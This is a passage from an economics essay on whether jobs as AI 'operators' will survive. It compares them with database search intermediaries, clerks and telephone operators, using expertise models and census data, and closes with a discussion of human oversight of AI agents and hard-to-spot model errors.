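Ide and Talamàs rank everyone, including the AI, on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption, so that a person can know more than the AI about one thing and less about another. Suppose problems need two kinds of knowledge, law and the hotel's own business, each in amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The manager has 0.4 of the law and 0.8 of the hotel's business, and the AI has 0.9 and 0.5. Then

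manager alone: 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%

AI alone: 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

both together: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of the problems get solved. If a later AI has 0.95 of the law and 0.9 of the hotel's business, it solves about 86% alone and the manager adds nothing. On this theory, knowing something the AI doesn't is what keeps a person useful, and skill at talking to the AI doesn't count unless it supplies that knowledge.

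### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask what automation does to the work that is left. They compare two kinds of American clerk whose routine tasks were ripe for computers:

| Change from 1980 to 2018 | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Software took over accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them the difficult discrepancies. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and their wages rose. For inventory clerks, software took over the difficult work of tracking and pricing and left counting and stocking. More people could do that, so wages fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Their plainer account, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), reports that wages rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation.

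The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. The next table uses invented expertise scores out of 10 to show what happens when software takes over the wording of prompts.

| Job | Tasks | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | Wording prompts 5, running tests 3, filing prompts 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lawyer | Legal judgement 9, interviewing clients 7, wording prompts 5 | 7 | 8 |

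The prompt engineer's remaining work becomes easier, so more people can do it and it pays less. The lawyer's becomes harder and more valuable.

The theory only partly fits search intermediaries. If the commands were the expert part of the job, simpler systems should have produced many more searchers on lower pay. Millions of people did start searching, but as an unpaid part of other jobs. Autor and Thompson assume that an occupation's own workers must still do whatever the machine leaves, but here clients took over the remaining tasks. Review librarians look more like the accounting clerks, because they lost the ordinary searches and kept the hard ones, though wage figures would be needed to confirm this. Their numbers also fell for a different reason, which was that libraries had too few clients for their qualified searchers. Autor and Thompson mainly attribute the loss of accounting clerks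 to a shortage of qualified people, though they accept saturated demand as a plausible alternative.

The future of AI operators therefore depends partly on whether anyone needs a separate person to do the work that AI leaves undone. The job postings that Vu and Oppenlaender studied suggest that employers are adding this work to existing jobs.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators were also go-betweens who lost most of their work when people learned to do it themselves. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States had this job. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, had invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls. Later versions let callers dial numbers themselves.

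Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that when cities changed to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed an operator, and the women who handled them tended to be older and better trained. This fits Garicano's theory better than database searching does, perhaps because callers could tell when they had failed to get through.

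Women who had been operators when their city changed were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paid jobs. Younger women entering the labour market found jobs at the usual rate, as typists, secretaries and food service workers. Autor and Thompson likewise say that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those whose expertise has lost its value.

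National employment figures for telephone operators would have misled an observer in 1930. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that operators were 65% of nearly 215,000 telephone workers in the 1920 census, or about 140,000. By 1930 there were nearly 190,000 operators, although 32% of the telephones in AT&T's Bell System already had dials, because the telephone network was growing fast enough to hide the losses. Mediated searching also grew for several years after the evening services opened, so rising demand for AI skills today doesn't rule out a fall later.

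The change was slow. AT&T, which dominated the industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and finished in 1978, 89 years after Strowger's invention. Operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped people who were lost, so AT&T needed new accounting, handsets, numbers and directories, and had to teach the public to dial. Some customers resented having to do it. The equipment also paid only in large places, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A town with 45,000 telephones has

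45,000 × 44,999 / 2 = 1.01 billion

possible connections, but a village has few.

Search intermediaries were less closely tied to their clients' work, which may be why they declined within two decades. An AI operator whose agents handle a company's payments and staff records could last longer than one who writes prompts for colleagues. Some of that work will still be temporary. Telephone exchanges needed extra operators in the months before they switched to dial, and those jobs ended when the new equipment started running. The work of connecting agents to a company's old systems may end in a similar way.

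Telephone operators and search intermediaries are familiar examples because they mostly vanished, so they can show how go-betweens disappear but not how often. Accounting clerks, who had as much reason to fear the computer, are still numerous and better paid.

### How AI differs from Dialog

Models change every few months, so knowledge of one model's quirks may be out of date within a year. The National Library of Medicine's command system lasted about 25 years, which gave searchers who learned it decades to benefit. Rapid change gives ordinary users a good reason not to learn each model's quirks. It also favours a very small number of operators at the companies that make the models, and works against those employed elsewhere. If a new model's quirks take 20 hours to learn, a thousand users would need 20,000 hours between them, while one engineer at the vendor can learn them in 20 and put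 the remedies into the system prompt. Rapid change also reduces the value of experience, which was a large part of the librarians' advantage.

**AI can be the intermediary.** PubMed translated a query into MeSH terms, but it didn't ask a doctor what the search was for. A chatbot can ask, choose the sources, run the search and explain the result, and one model can write prompts for another or check its actions. This difference is the most serious problem for the view that operators will survive as searchers did, because searchers moved to harder questions that machines couldn't yet handle. Operators may have no such questions to move to, or may have them only briefly. The difference would matter less if models remained poor at asking the most important question, as they were in Hua and colleagues' case of the vomiting patient.

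Dialog only found information, but an AI agent can also act on it, for example by sending a refund or changing a program. People can therefore delegate far more work to agents, and there is more damage to prevent, so demand for oversight rises. This favours people like the hotel manager, who know the subject and have learned enough about agents to supervise them, over AI specialists.

**AI's errors can be hard to see.** Database searches also had hidden errors, but only omissions, since the articles on a printout did exist. A model's answer can omit something important and also state something false, in equally fluent prose. This increases the need for expert checking more than the demand for it. Suppose a client asks a model 100 questions, gets ten wrong answers and spots three of them. An expert might hear about three problems when there are ten. If a better model gives only four wrong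 answers per 100 questions, but they are so subtle that the client spots one in eight, the expert will hear about one problem in every 200 questions when there are eight.

Hidden errors therefore reduce demand for operators when clients alone decide whether to seek help, but increase it when an outsider can insist on seeing the work. Patent examiners and journal editors were those outsiders for database searchers. For AI operators, the outsider could be a court, an insurer or a regulator such as the European Commission.
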